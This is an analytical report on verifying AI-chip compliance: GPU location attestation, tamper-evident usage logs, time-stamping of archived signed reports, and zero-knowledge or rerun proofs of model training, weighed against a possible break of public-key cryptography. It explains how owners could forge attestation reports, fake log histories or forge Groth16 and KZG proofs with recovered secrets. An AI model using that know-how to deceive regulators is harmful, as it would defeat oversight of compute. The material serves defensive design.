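Nvidia is introducing location checks before any law requires them. On 30 November it announced that it will require non-US neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which it said already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It will also continue its own checks at customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gave no start date and did not say which chips the requirement covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

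Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free and open-source, and uses cryptography to verify the integrity of GPUs. The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News relays a report that attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The older H100 can also produce attestation reports, so this is probably a limit of the tool rather than of the chips. If the tool accepts unsigned data from older GPUs, a dishonest owner could falsify that data without having to forge a signature.

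Nvidia's announcement does not name the signature algorithm. If Fleet Intelligence relies on the GPU's identity key, the algorithm is probably ECDSA on P-384, but Nvidia would also have to say what protects the location data in transit from the server. IAPS left the choice of keys and protocols to future research. The implementation plan specifies signed certificates and encrypted connections, but no signature algorithm.

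Congress appears to be leaving the choice of algorithm to the Commerce Department. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have the department issue standards for chip security mechanisms. The location requirement in an amendment drafted for the House that August doesn't name an algorithm either. It calls for technology that is "feasible and appropriate" when the law is enacted. The amendment would give the department a year to impose the requirement, instead of the 180 days in the version Legis1 describes. If the department's standards accepted any signature that existing servers can make, they would allow location checks that rely on P-256 keys in old TPMs.

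## Usage logs and archived compliance records

To find out what a chip did in the past, a regulator needs a usage log and needs to know that nobody has edited it. Hashes can reveal edits without any signature, so a log keeps part of its value after a mathematical break of public-key cryptography. But they can't show who wrote an entry or which of two conflicting logs is genuine. Signed reports that have been archived for years are more exposed than logs, unless someone protects them before the break.

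Cloud companies' billing records are one kind of usage log. Ansari rates them as usable for governance today, because providers already track chip-hours, chip types and power draw. However, these records don't cover companies that run their own chips, and they don't show which model a customer trained.

### Recording what a chip trained

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a log that would let inspectors find out what a chip had trained.

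1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip. If the owner knew the schedule, they could swap in a different model's weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and computes their hash.
3. The firmware either stores the hash in memory on the chip that only firmware can write to, or has the chip sign the hash and send it to a server the regulator trusts. In the server version, the chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges the hash.
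4. Later, an inspector asks the developer for the weights behind the hash and for a record of the training that produced them. The developer cannot hand over different weights, because their hash would not match.

Whether the training record is honest is a separate problem, which the log does not solve.

Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, about 95% of chips would log at least one snapshot in a month. A developer with 100,000 chips would log about 10,000 hashes a day and pass a million in 15 weeks, so the regulator needs an efficient way to check a single entry.

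### Proving one entry among a million

The simplest way to make edits visible is a hash chain, in which each hash covers a new record and the previous hash. If *H* is the hash function and *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub> are the records, the chain is *c*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>1</sub>), *c*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>) and *c*<sub>3</sub> = *H*(*c*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub>). Changing *r*<sub>1</sub> changes every hash after it. A regulator who noted *c*<sub>3</sub> in March can recompute the chain in December and see whether anyone has altered the first three records.

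A hash chain is slow to check because the regulator needs every later record to confirm an early one. In a log of 1,048,576 records, each a 32-byte hash, confirming the first record requires about 34 megabytes of data.

A Merkle tree needs far less data. With four records, the log's operator hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then hashes these in pairs to get *e* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *f* = *H*(*c*, *d*), and then computes the top value *t* = *H*(*e*, *f*). To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator sends the regulator that record along with *d* and *e*. The regulator hashes the record to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *f*, combines *e* with *f*, and checks that the result is *t*. The hashes sent with the record are called an inclusion proof. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of 2<sup>20</sup> records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.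 Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier version. If the log grows from four records to eight, the new top value is *H*(*t*, *u*), where *t* is the old top value and *u* covers the four new records. The operator sends *u*, and a regulator who kept *t* can compute *H*(*t*, *u*) and compare it with the new top value. If the operator had altered one of the first four records, the two values would not match.

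Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify both proofs in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which covers public logs of the certificates that identify websites. They note that the method works for any kind of data. A consistency proof for 2<sup>20</sup> records takes at most 21 hashes. Their design adds a 0 byte before hashing a record and a 1 byte before hashing a pair of hashes. Without these different bytes, a dishonest operator could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a record.

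The operator signs the tree's top value at regular intervals, together with the number of records and the time. This signed tree head is the only part of the tree that depends on public-key cryptography.

### False entries

A log can preserve false entries as well as true ones. In Shavit's server version, the owner controls the connection between the chip and the server. An owner who had recovered the chip's private key could intercept the hash of a forbidden model and send a signed hash of a permitted one instead. If the server's acknowledgement names the hash it received, the chip can detect the switch and stay frozen, unless the owner forges the acknowledgement too. A regulator could therefore block this attack by protecting the acknowledgement with a stronger algorithm, even if the chip's signature were weak.

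The version that stores hashes on the chip doesn't need to sign them, because an inspector reads them directly from the hardware. But it depends on the firmware, and someone who could forge the manufacturer's firmware signature could install firmware that logs false hashes. Shavit expects inspectors to catch most physical tampering because it damages the chip, but forged firmware leaves no damage, and the owner could restore the genuine version before a visit. Shavit suggests that chips may have to attest to their firmware well before an inspection, to stop owners from installing the right version at the last minute, but if public-key cryptography broke, the owner could forge that attestation too.

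Shavit presents the two storage methods as alternatives, but using both would be safer. If a hash on the chip differed from the one on the server, an inspector would know that someone had forged a message. By Shavit's figures, if a developer had 100,000 H100s and the rules set a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of twice the threshold within 30 days of its end. That number is manageable, since Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year.

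### Rewritten histories and split views

A regulator who holds an old tree head can detect any change to the records it covers, even after every public-key signature has failed. To hide a change, the operator would have to find different records that produce the same root hash, which is infeasible because hashes keep most of their strength against quantum computers. The check works whether or not the tree head was signed, as long as the regulator's copy is safe.

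A newcomer, such as a state that joins a treaty in its third year, a new auditor or a court, has no old head to compare. Someone who had recovered the log's private key could build a separate, false tree, in which a chip ran for 10 hours instead of 1,000, and sign its head. All inclusion proofs from the false tree and all consistency proofs between its heads would be valid, so the newcomer could not tell that an older log existed.

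The operator of a log can also deceive people without breaking any cryptography, by showing different trees to different people, which is called a split view. For example, one government might see a log with 1,000 hours and another a log with 10. Each log grows consistently from then on, so neither government will notice unless they compare heads. *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, an earlier draft of the certificate-log standard, stated that Merkle trees avoid the need to "blindly trust" logs, because such comparisons expose the deception. Laurie and colleagues' version is more cautious and tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party, because it does not define a way for users to share what they have seen.

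Before a break, signatures at least make a split view risky for the operator. Two signed heads with the same number of records but different top values prove misconduct, and Laurie and colleagues point out that the operator cannot deny signing them. After a break, a dishonest operator can claim that one of the heads was forged, and an outsider could frame an honest operator by forging a second head.

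Receipts have the same problem. When a log accepts an entry, its operator issues a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the entry to the tree within a set time. If the entry never appears, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke that promise. Once receipts can be forged, a developer could use a fake one to support a false claim that it submitted a hash in March.

### Witnesses and published heads

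Witnesses make a split view much harder. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last tree head it accepted. When the operator issues a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the head only if the proof is valid. Other people accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

For example, a treaty might appoint seven witnesses and require five of them to sign each head. If two are dishonest and will sign anything, two conflicting heads could collect at most nine signatures in total, because each of the five honest witnesses will sign only one head. Both heads would need ten signatures in total to be accepted. If the dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the five honest ones can still approve a genuine head.

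This calculation assumes that nobody can forge a witness's signature. If all seven use P-256 and P-256 fails, a forger who recovers five keys can approve any head, so the witnesses should sign with an algorithm that would remain secure. If they didn't, a newcomer could still ask several of them for the old heads in their files, in person or over a connection protected by a shared secret key.

Publishing the heads avoids the need for signatures on the records they cover. A SHA-256 tree head is 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough for a newspaper notice. To replace it later, a forger would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper. The rules should name the newspaper in advance, because otherwise the operator could print different heads in two newspapers. Publication protects only the records up to that date, so with weekly notices, entries made since the last notice would still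 depend on signatures or witnesses.

Rival governments could exchange log heads at meetings and keep their own copies. A year of daily heads takes up less than 12 kilobytes and reveals nothing about the models.

| What a verifier relies on after the log's signature algorithm breaks | Can the verifier detect a false history? |
|---|---|
| The verifier's own copy of an old tree head | Yes, for records up to that head |
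| A head signed only by the operator | No |
| A head signed by witnesses using the same algorithm | No, unless the witnesses can confirm it from their files |
| A head signed by enough honest witnesses using a surviving algorithm | Yes |
| A head printed in an agreed publication | Yes, for records up to that date |

Under Laurie and colleagues' rules, a log cannot switch to a new signature algorithm, so the operator has to freeze the old log and start another. The operator should send the frozen log's final head to witnesses and publish it in print while the old signature is still trustworthy. Otherwise a forger could later circulate a different one. The operator could also make the old log's final head the first record in the new log, which would link the two logs.

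### Reports signed years earlier

Many compliance records will never go into a log. A regulator may have signed attestation reports, export declarations and usage totals on file, and may need them years later for an investigation. Replacing the signature algorithm protects new reports but not the records already on file.

If a chip signed a report in March 2026 stating that it had run for 1,000 hours, an owner who recovers the private key in 2030 could sign another report with the same date, stating 10 hours. The new signature would be valid because the date is only text inside the message. The regulator's nonce would not prevent this, because the owner could copy it from the genuine report. Scrapping the chip would not prevent it either, because the owner could calculate the private key from the public key in the old certificate.

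The regulator kept the original and knows which report is real. But a court or a foreign government has only the regulator's word for it, since the regulator could also have recovered the key and forged its copy. Likewise, if a rival forged an old report to show that an honest owner had broken a treaty limit, the owner could not prove which version was real.

A dishonest owner can benefit without forging anything, by claiming that someone else forged a true report of 1,000 hours. The owner can make this claim as soon as people believe that forgery is possible, which may be well before anyone forges a report. The claim is already slightly plausible for reports signed using P-256. If Cook's guess at the cost of recovering a key is right, forgery would be unlikely in a dispute over one company's paperwork but conceivable in a dispute between governments.

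If 256-bit elliptic curves failed but 384-bit curves did not, part of an old attestation record could remain good evidence. An Nvidia GPU's P-384 signature would still show which firmware the GPU had run, but the P-256 signature on an Intel quote from the same server would no longer prove what software the server had loaded.

### Renewing the evidence before the break

Archivists have a standard way to protect signatures that may still be needed after their algorithms are broken. It relies on time-stamps, which are signed statements from an independent authority that it saw a certain hash at a certain time. *RFC 4998* (Gondrom, 2007) describes how to cover many records with one time-stamp by putting their hashes in a tree and time-stamping only the top value. For compliance records, the procedure would be as follows.

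1. Collect the records, along with everything someone would need to check them later. For an attestation report, that includes the signature, the certificate chain, the revocation answers and the manufacturer's reference values.
2. Check every signature now and note the result, while a valid signature still means something.
3. Add a random value to each record, hash them together, and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. Without the random value, someone who saw the hash of a short report could guess its contents by trying every plausible number of hours.
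4. Have an authority time-stamp the top value using an algorithm that should survive, such as ML-DSA or a hash-based signature. Print the top value in a newspaper as well, or give copies to several governments.
5. Store each record with its inclusion proof and the time-stamp.
6. Repeat the time-stamp before its own algorithm weakens.

The procedure needs little storage or computation. A tree for 2<sup>20</sup> records takes up about 67 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can build it in seconds once it has hashed the records. The authority sees only one hash, so developers do not have to reveal their reports to it. Gondrom adds that an archivist can delete one record without affecting the proofs for the others, which would help if a developer had a right to have confidential material destroyed. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, can already renew the time-stamps in these records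 and upgrade their hashes, according to Keyfactor, a security company.

When a forged report turns up in 2030, the investigator can check it against the tree from 2026, in which only the genuine report has an inclusion proof. The genuine report's signature must have come from the chip, because it existed before anyone could have forged it. This reasoning holds only if the time-stamp is still reliable in 2030 and its date is earlier than the break.

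Renewal keeps the time-stamp reliable. Under the standard, *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, the new time-stamp covers both the original data and the earlier time-stamps, and the archivist must obtain it before anyone can compromise the old method. For example, an RSA time-stamp from 2020 could receive an ML-DSA time-stamp in 2027. If a quantum computer broke RSA in 2032, the ML-DSA time-stamp would still show that the RSA one existed in 2027, when nobody could forge it. If even one renewal is late, the data and time-stamps before it are no longer reliable evidence, because someone could have forged them.

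Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the standard, distinguish between two kinds of renewal. If only the signature algorithm is weakening, the archivist hashes the old time-stamp and has the result time-stamped. If the hash function is weakening, the archivist has to build a new hash tree by hashing all the original records again. That is much more work for Shavit's snapshots, because someone would have to keep the model weights and not just their hashes. The more urgent threat is to signatures, which requires only the first kind of renewal.

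Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the December disclosures made the ability to change algorithms a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. An archive therefore needs someone responsible for renewing its time-stamps for as long as the records might matter.

### What a late time-stamp cannot repair

After public-key cryptography breaks, a new time-stamp shows only that a record existed on the day it was stamped. If a genuine report and a forged one are both time-stamped in 2031, they are equally convincing. An archivist can still preserve the records but cannot recover the proof of who signed them.

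Older evidence may settle some cases. If a log's operator published a tree head before the break, anyone can still check old records against it. Old RSA time-stamps would also remain valid if only elliptic curves had failed, and an archivist could still renew them. Billing records held by a separate cloud company might show that a chip ran for far more than 10 hours. But if only the accused owner and the regulator making the accusation hold copies of a report, no cryptographic method can show which of them is telling the truth.

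Time-stamps also cannot reveal a report that was false from the start or one that the owner never handed over. Numbering the reports in order would at least expose gaps.

A harder problem is that the date of the break may be unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found have always existed, and they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His remark is slight evidence against Wang's theory that the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015, but he may have meant only that the finding was new to the public or to Britain. Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

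A time-stamp made in December 2026 therefore protects well against people who learn the attack later, but poorly against anyone who already had it. That is probably good enough for a dispute between two companies, but in a dispute between major powers, each side could claim that the other's intelligence agency had been able to forge signatures for years. Treaty partners would be safer exchanging tree heads from the first day, before any dispute arises.

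### Why archives should not wait for the official deadlines

The US timetable covers replacing algorithms in working systems. Agencies have until 2031 to replace signatures on the most important systems and until 2035 to finish the whole transition, according to Matishak and Martin. If an archive waited until 2031, its older records could become worthless in the meantime. The NSA's announcement of 2 December listed steps such as making an inventory of digital signatures and planning hardware replacements, but none of them concerned records already signed.

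Most signatures made before December 2026 are probably still worth time-stamping, because the assurance that there is no immediate and widespread threat suggests that few people could have forged them. That will become less true as others rediscover the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned their own move for several years from now but brought it forward to mid-2027, which gives a rough idea of how much time they think is safe.

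A regulator could time-stamp an existing archive within days, without waiting for new chips. Records signed with 256-bit curves are the most urgent, including Intel quotes and reports from older TPMs. But since one hash tree can cover every record, the regulator might as well include the P-384 and RSA records at the same time.

Ansari cites an estimate that new hardware for on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Even if work began now, its logs would not be widespread until between 2032 and the end of 2034, after the US deadline for replacing signatures on important systems. The hardware's designers therefore have little reason to rely on RSA or elliptic curves alone.

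## Mathematical proofs about how a model was trained

A usage log can show which weights a chip held on a given day, but not how the developer produced them. A zero-knowledge proof of training could show how they were produced without revealing the weights or the training data to an inspector. The developer first publishes a commitment to each, a short value such as a hash that binds the developer to one set of contents. The proof then shows that a stated procedure produces the committed model from the committed data. A proof of inference shows only that a committed model gave a certain output for a certain prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

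Neither kind of proof rules out a second model that the developer trained in secret. But both work without a signature from a chip, because the regulator checks the calculation and doesn't need to know which machine sent the proof. Whether a proof stays reliable if public-key cryptography breaks therefore depends on the mathematics it uses.

### Soundness and zero knowledge

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the two main properties. A proof system protects the regulator if it is sound, meaning that a cheating prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It protects the developer if it is zero-knowledge, meaning that the checker learns only that the statement is true.

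The system for proving inference in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) is sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few values calculated from the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

In most of these systems, the prover encodes every intermediate value of the computation in polynomials that satisfy certain equations only if each step was correct. The checker tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so with 2<sup>255</sup> possible points, a false equation passes with probability below 2<sup>−235</sup>. The prover must commit to the polynomials before learning the point, and the effect of breaking public-key cryptography depends on the commitment method.

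### Pairing-based proofs and their hidden number

SNARKs are short proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Many of them use KZG commitments, which depend on a secret number *s*. Whoever sets up the system picks *s*, publishes the curve points *G*, *sG*, *s*<sup>2</sup>*G* and so on, then destroys *s*. A prover can combine the published points to get *f*(*s*)*G*, the commitment to a polynomial *f*, without learning *s*.

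Suppose the prover wants to show that *f*(*z*) = *v*. If this is true, *f*(*x*) − *v* divides exactly by *x* − *z*, so the prover works out the quotient *q*(*x*) and sends *q*(*s*)*G*. The checker must then confirm that *f*(*s*) − *v* = *q*(*s*) × (*s* − *z*), although these numbers are hidden inside curve points. A pairing, a function that exists on certain curves, lets the checker multiply two hidden numbers and compare the result.

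For example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup> + 1 and *s* = 7. The true value of *f*(3) is 10, the quotient is *x* + 3, and the check succeeds because 50 − 10 = 10 × 4. A cheat who doesn't know *s* can't prove the false claim that *f*(3) = 22, because *x*<sup>2</sup> − 21 is not divisible by *x* − 3 and so there is no quotient polynomial to evaluate. But a cheat who knows *s* can solve 50 − 22 = *q* × 4 directly to get *q* = 7, then send 7*G*, and the false claim passes.

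The point *sG* hides *s* in the same way that a public key *dG* hides the private key *d*. Anyone who can find *s* from *sG*, which is called computing a discrete logarithm, can therefore prove false statements. Large projects generate *s* in a ceremony where each participant contributes a random share, and *s* stays secret if even one participant destroys theirs. This protects against dishonest participants but not against an attacker who calculates *s* from the published points. One setup can serve many proof systems, so a single calculation could undermine all of them.

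Groth16, a widely used SNARK from 2016, has a separate setup for each program. A simplified Groth16 proof hides three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* in curve points, and the checker confirms that *ab* = *αβ* + *p* + *cδ*. Here *α*, *β* and *δ* are setup secrets, and *p* depends on the setup and the statement. Without these secrets, a prover can find a suitable *c* only by having data that make the statement true. Someone who has recovered the secrets can pick any *a* and *b* and solve for *c*. For example, if *α* = 2, *β* = 3, *δ* = 4, *p* = 6, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, then *c* = 2, since 20 = 6 + 6 + 8.

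The same forgery explains why old Groth16 proofs would keep the model's weights private even after a break. An honest prover mixes fresh random values into *a* and *b*, and the equation then fixes *c*. A forger who knows nothing about the model would choose *a* and *b* at random and solve for *c*, and would get proofs with exactly the same distribution. If the setup was done correctly, a genuine proof therefore contains no information about the weights, so no amount of computing power could extract them from it. After a break, though, old proofs would no longer convince a newcomer who couldn't tell when they were made. A time-stamp from before the break would fix that, as it would for a signed report.

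Some systems have no setup secret but still rely on discrete logarithms. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT commits to weights using many curve points, and nobody is supposed to know how those points are related. If a trainer discovered that *G*<sub>2</sub> = 5*G*<sub>1</sub>, the weights 3 and 4 would have the same commitment as the weights 13 and 2, because 3 + 5 × 4 and 13 + 5 × 2 both equal 23. The trainer could then commit to a model, wait to see the auditor's test questions, and swap in a model tuned to answer them. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security, but that figure holds only if discrete logarithms remain hard.

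Their system uses BLS12-381, a pairing-friendly curve of the kind on the NSA's list. The coordinates of its points are 381 bits long, but Valsorda points out that its group size is only 255 bits. If the *N*/3 speculation is right, the curve would offer about 85 bits of security against an attack that depends on group size, or about 127 against one that depends on coordinate size. No published work establishes which size matters.

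### Hash-based proofs

A STARK replaces the curve points with a Merkle tree and random spot checks. The prover evaluates each polynomial at more points than necessary, such as 2 million points for a polynomial with 1 million coefficients, and publishes the top value of a tree containing the full table of results. Two different polynomials of that size differ at more than half of those points, so a prover can't alter just a few entries and still have a valid table. The checker asks for entries at random positions and uses inclusion proofs to confirm that they were in the tree from the start.

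The checker also needs evidence that the table comes from a polynomial. The usual test, called FRI, repeatedly folds the polynomial in half. For example, the even terms of *f*(*x*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*x*<sup>2</sup> + 4*x*<sup>3</sup> give 1 + 3*y* and the odd terms give 2 + 4*y*, where *y* = *x*<sup>2</sup>. If the checker picks the random number 5, the prover adds five times the odd part to the even part and commits to the result, 11 + 23*y*. To check this at *x* = 1, the checker asks for *f*(1) = 10 and *f*(−1) = −2. Half their sum is 4 and half their difference is 6, and 4 + 5 × 6 = 34, which matches 11 + 23. After 20 folds, a polynomial with a million coefficients shrinks to a single number.

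All the random numbers are public, so Shor's algorithm has no secret to recover, and a quantum computer weakens the hashes only modestly.

A system's name doesn't reliably show whether it relies on elliptic curves. Anthropic calls its FlashProve system a zkSNARK, though according to Solberg it uses Merkle trees and no curves. Engineers also often shrink a large STARK by making a Groth16 proof that the STARK is valid. A regulator that receives only the Groth16 proof is relying on a pairing, so it should ask for the STARK too.

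### The proximity-gap conjectures

The checker must sample more positions when a false table is closer to a valid one. Designers who wanted small proofs assumed that false tables were farther from every valid table than anyone had proved. The accompanying table shows the effect of this assumption for a polynomial evaluated at twice as many points as it has coefficients.

| Distance at which the test is assumed to work | Chance that one check misses | Bits of security from 128 checks | Checks needed for 128 bits |
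|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (half the minimum distance) | 75% | 53 | 309 |
| 29.3% (Johnson radius) | 70.7% | 64 | 256 |
| 50% (capacity) | 50% | 128 | 128 |

The assumption that the test works almost up to capacity is called the proximity-gap conjecture. When the checker combines two tables using a random number, as in folding, and either table is far from valid, nearly every combination should be far from valid too. Mathematicians had proved this up to the Johnson radius, but many deployed systems relied on it well beyond that.

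In late 2025, researchers disproved several versions of the conjecture. Kadianakis (2025) warned in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. The foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, asked developers to reach 128 bits by the end of 2026 using only proven results. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) added a family of counterexamples just below capacity.

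Later results were more encouraging. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that over prime fields, only a manageable number of valid tables can lie near any given table, at any fixed distance short of capacity. They started from an Ethereum Foundation contest entry that had passed the Johnson radius by about 0.004 percentage points, and worked out the general result with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Jeronimo soon extended it to proximity gaps, as Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi explain in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026). These results are consistent with Kambiré's counterexamples, which move closer to capacity as the tables grow.

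The new theorems do not yet restore the old margins. They apply only when the number system is much larger than the table. The required size grows as a power of the table's length, and that power depends on how close to capacity the designer wants to go. If the power were 10, a table with 2<sup>20</sup> entries would need a number system of about 2<sup>328</sup> elements for 128 bits of security, which is more than today's fast systems use. Below the Johnson radius, the proven bounds have improved. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes*, credit a 2025 paper with cutting the proven error by a factor of about the table's length, or about 20 bits for a million entries.

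A regulator can therefore avoid the dispute by requiring proven bounds and accepting larger proofs. If a conjecture is disproved, a software update can restore security by sampling more positions, which would not work if someone recovered a setup secret. Sable already uses proven bounds, under which a cheater has a 2<sup>−103</sup> chance of success.

That figure may overstate security against an attacker with a quantum computer. In most systems the sampled positions come from hashing the prover's commitments, so a cheating prover can keep changing the table slightly until the positions happen to miss the errors. Grover's algorithm could in theory reduce 2<sup>103</sup> such attempts to about 2<sup>52</sup>. If the regulator picked the positions after receiving the commitments, the prover would get only one attempt. The prover's chance of success would be about 2<sup>−73</sup>, because 30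 of Sable's 103 bits come from a puzzle that only slows repeated attempts. However, such a proof would convince only the regulator, since nobody else could be sure the positions were random.

### What the proofs cost

A Groth16 proof on BLS12-381 is 192 bytes, regardless of the computation's size. Hash-based proofs are far larger. The table compares published systems, using Liang and colleagues' figures for all except Sable. The hardware differs between rows, and most of the proving times exclude the time needed to commit to the model.

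| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' system | Training a simple statistical model | about 1,000 | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 350 MB |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds | 1.6 MB |
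| zkLLMPoT | Testing a finished language model on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | under 0.5 seconds | 18–21 MB |
| Sable | Running a language model on 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | 141 MB |

The two language-model systems look better than the rest mainly because they don't prove any training. Despite having "proof of training" in its title, *zkLLMPoT* proves only how well a finished model does on questions that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. A regulator could use that to check that a model passes a safety test, but not to check how much computation went into the model or what data the developer used. Liang and colleagues also calculated their times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete run may take longer.

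Proofs of inference work for much larger models. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Solberg reports that its proofs are about 19 MB each and hide the weights, and that one H100 processes about 111 tokens a second. By default, though, each proof checks only one output token. The protocol has a security proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but the program that implements it has only been tested. FlashProve's commitment to the weights is guaranteed to keep them secret for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by hiding the weights afresh in every proof.

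*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve costs 70 to 95 times as much as ordinary inference. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model without a proof and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. An auditor could easily afford that for a sample of requests.

Sable also changes the model slightly. Chips normally calculate with rounded fractions, and the results depend on the order in which they add numbers, so there is no single right answer to prove. Solberg replaces the fractions with whole numbers. The converted 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A regulator would have to make sure the developer serves the converted version.

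### How far this is from frontier training

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for months, involves randomness, and has to carry its state from each step to the next. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 10.1 million parameters. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick would take more than a year, and training takes many thousands of steps.

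Sable's speed gives a more hopeful estimate. It proves about 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, counting two operations per parameter per token. At that rate, proving a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold for the EU's extra duties, would take one GPU about 110,000 years, or 100,000 GPUs a little over a year. The training itself would take about 800 years of H100 time if each chip sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the proof would need roughly 140 times as much chip time. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Sable does not handle the steps that calculate and apply changes to the weights, and the largest training runs use many times more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

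Proofs of frontier training therefore remain "egregiously expensive," as IFP put it, though proofs of inference are becoming less so. Developers are unlikely to accept a hundredfold increase in the cost of a training run to comply with a treaty.

### Rerunning parts of the training

Repeating a random sample of the training and checking whether the results match takes much less computation. Ansari traces this approach to proof-of-learning, a method by Jia and colleagues that Shavit later adapted for regulators under the name "proof-of-training-transcript".

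1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights and notes which data came between them. The regulator receives hashes of everything.
2. When training ends, the regulator picks some of the segments between snapshots at random.
3. A machine that both sides trust loads the snapshot and data for each chosen segment, checks them against the hashes, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

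Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the developer lied about a tenth of them. Checking 44 random segments would catch the lie 99% of the time, since 0.9<sup>44</sup> is about 0.01, and would repeat less than half a percent of the training. If only one segment were false, 44 checks would have a 0.44% chance of finding it. The regulator should also check that the first snapshot came from an agreed random seed. Otherwise the developer could start from a model trained in secret and leave that computation out of the record.

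The comparison can't be exact unless the trusted machine reproduces the original arithmetic, including the order of the additions. If the regulator allows small differences, a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within them. Liang and colleagues cite research on making training repeatable enough to avoid this. Shavit left a provably secure version of the method to future work, and Ansari classifies it as needing research and development.

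Breaking public-key cryptography would not help a developer pass the rerun itself, which depends on hashes and the trusted machine, but it could make communication with that machine insecure. If the machine sent its result over the internet with a P-256 signature, an attacker could change a fail to a pass and forge the signature, so inspectors from both sides should read the result on site. The machine also needs the real weights and data, which a zero-knowledge proof would have kept hidden. To prevent eavesdroppers from recording the encrypted transfer and decrypting it later, the developer could carry the drives to the machine by hand or use post-quantum encryption.

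## What earlier breaks of hardware keys showed

Since 2017, researchers have recovered private keys from security hardware in at least four well-documented cases. In each case, a manufacturer had used a sound algorithm in a flawed way or had left its keys exposed, and the researchers did not break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography itself. But all four flaws affected hardware that can attest to a computer's software, so they offer some evidence of how people discover a key break and how long the repair takes.

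### Private keys calculated from public ones

The ROCA case most resembles a mathematical break, because the attacker needed only the public key. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys since 2012 or earlier. An RSA key is the product of two secret prime numbers, as 33 is the product of 3 and 11. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software used a shortcut that made the primes less random than they needed to be. In a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness.

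| RSA key length | Longest time to recover the key on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | $8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

On average, the attack takes half as long and costs half as much. An attacker could also divide the work among 1,000 cores and recover any 2,048-bit key within 51 days.

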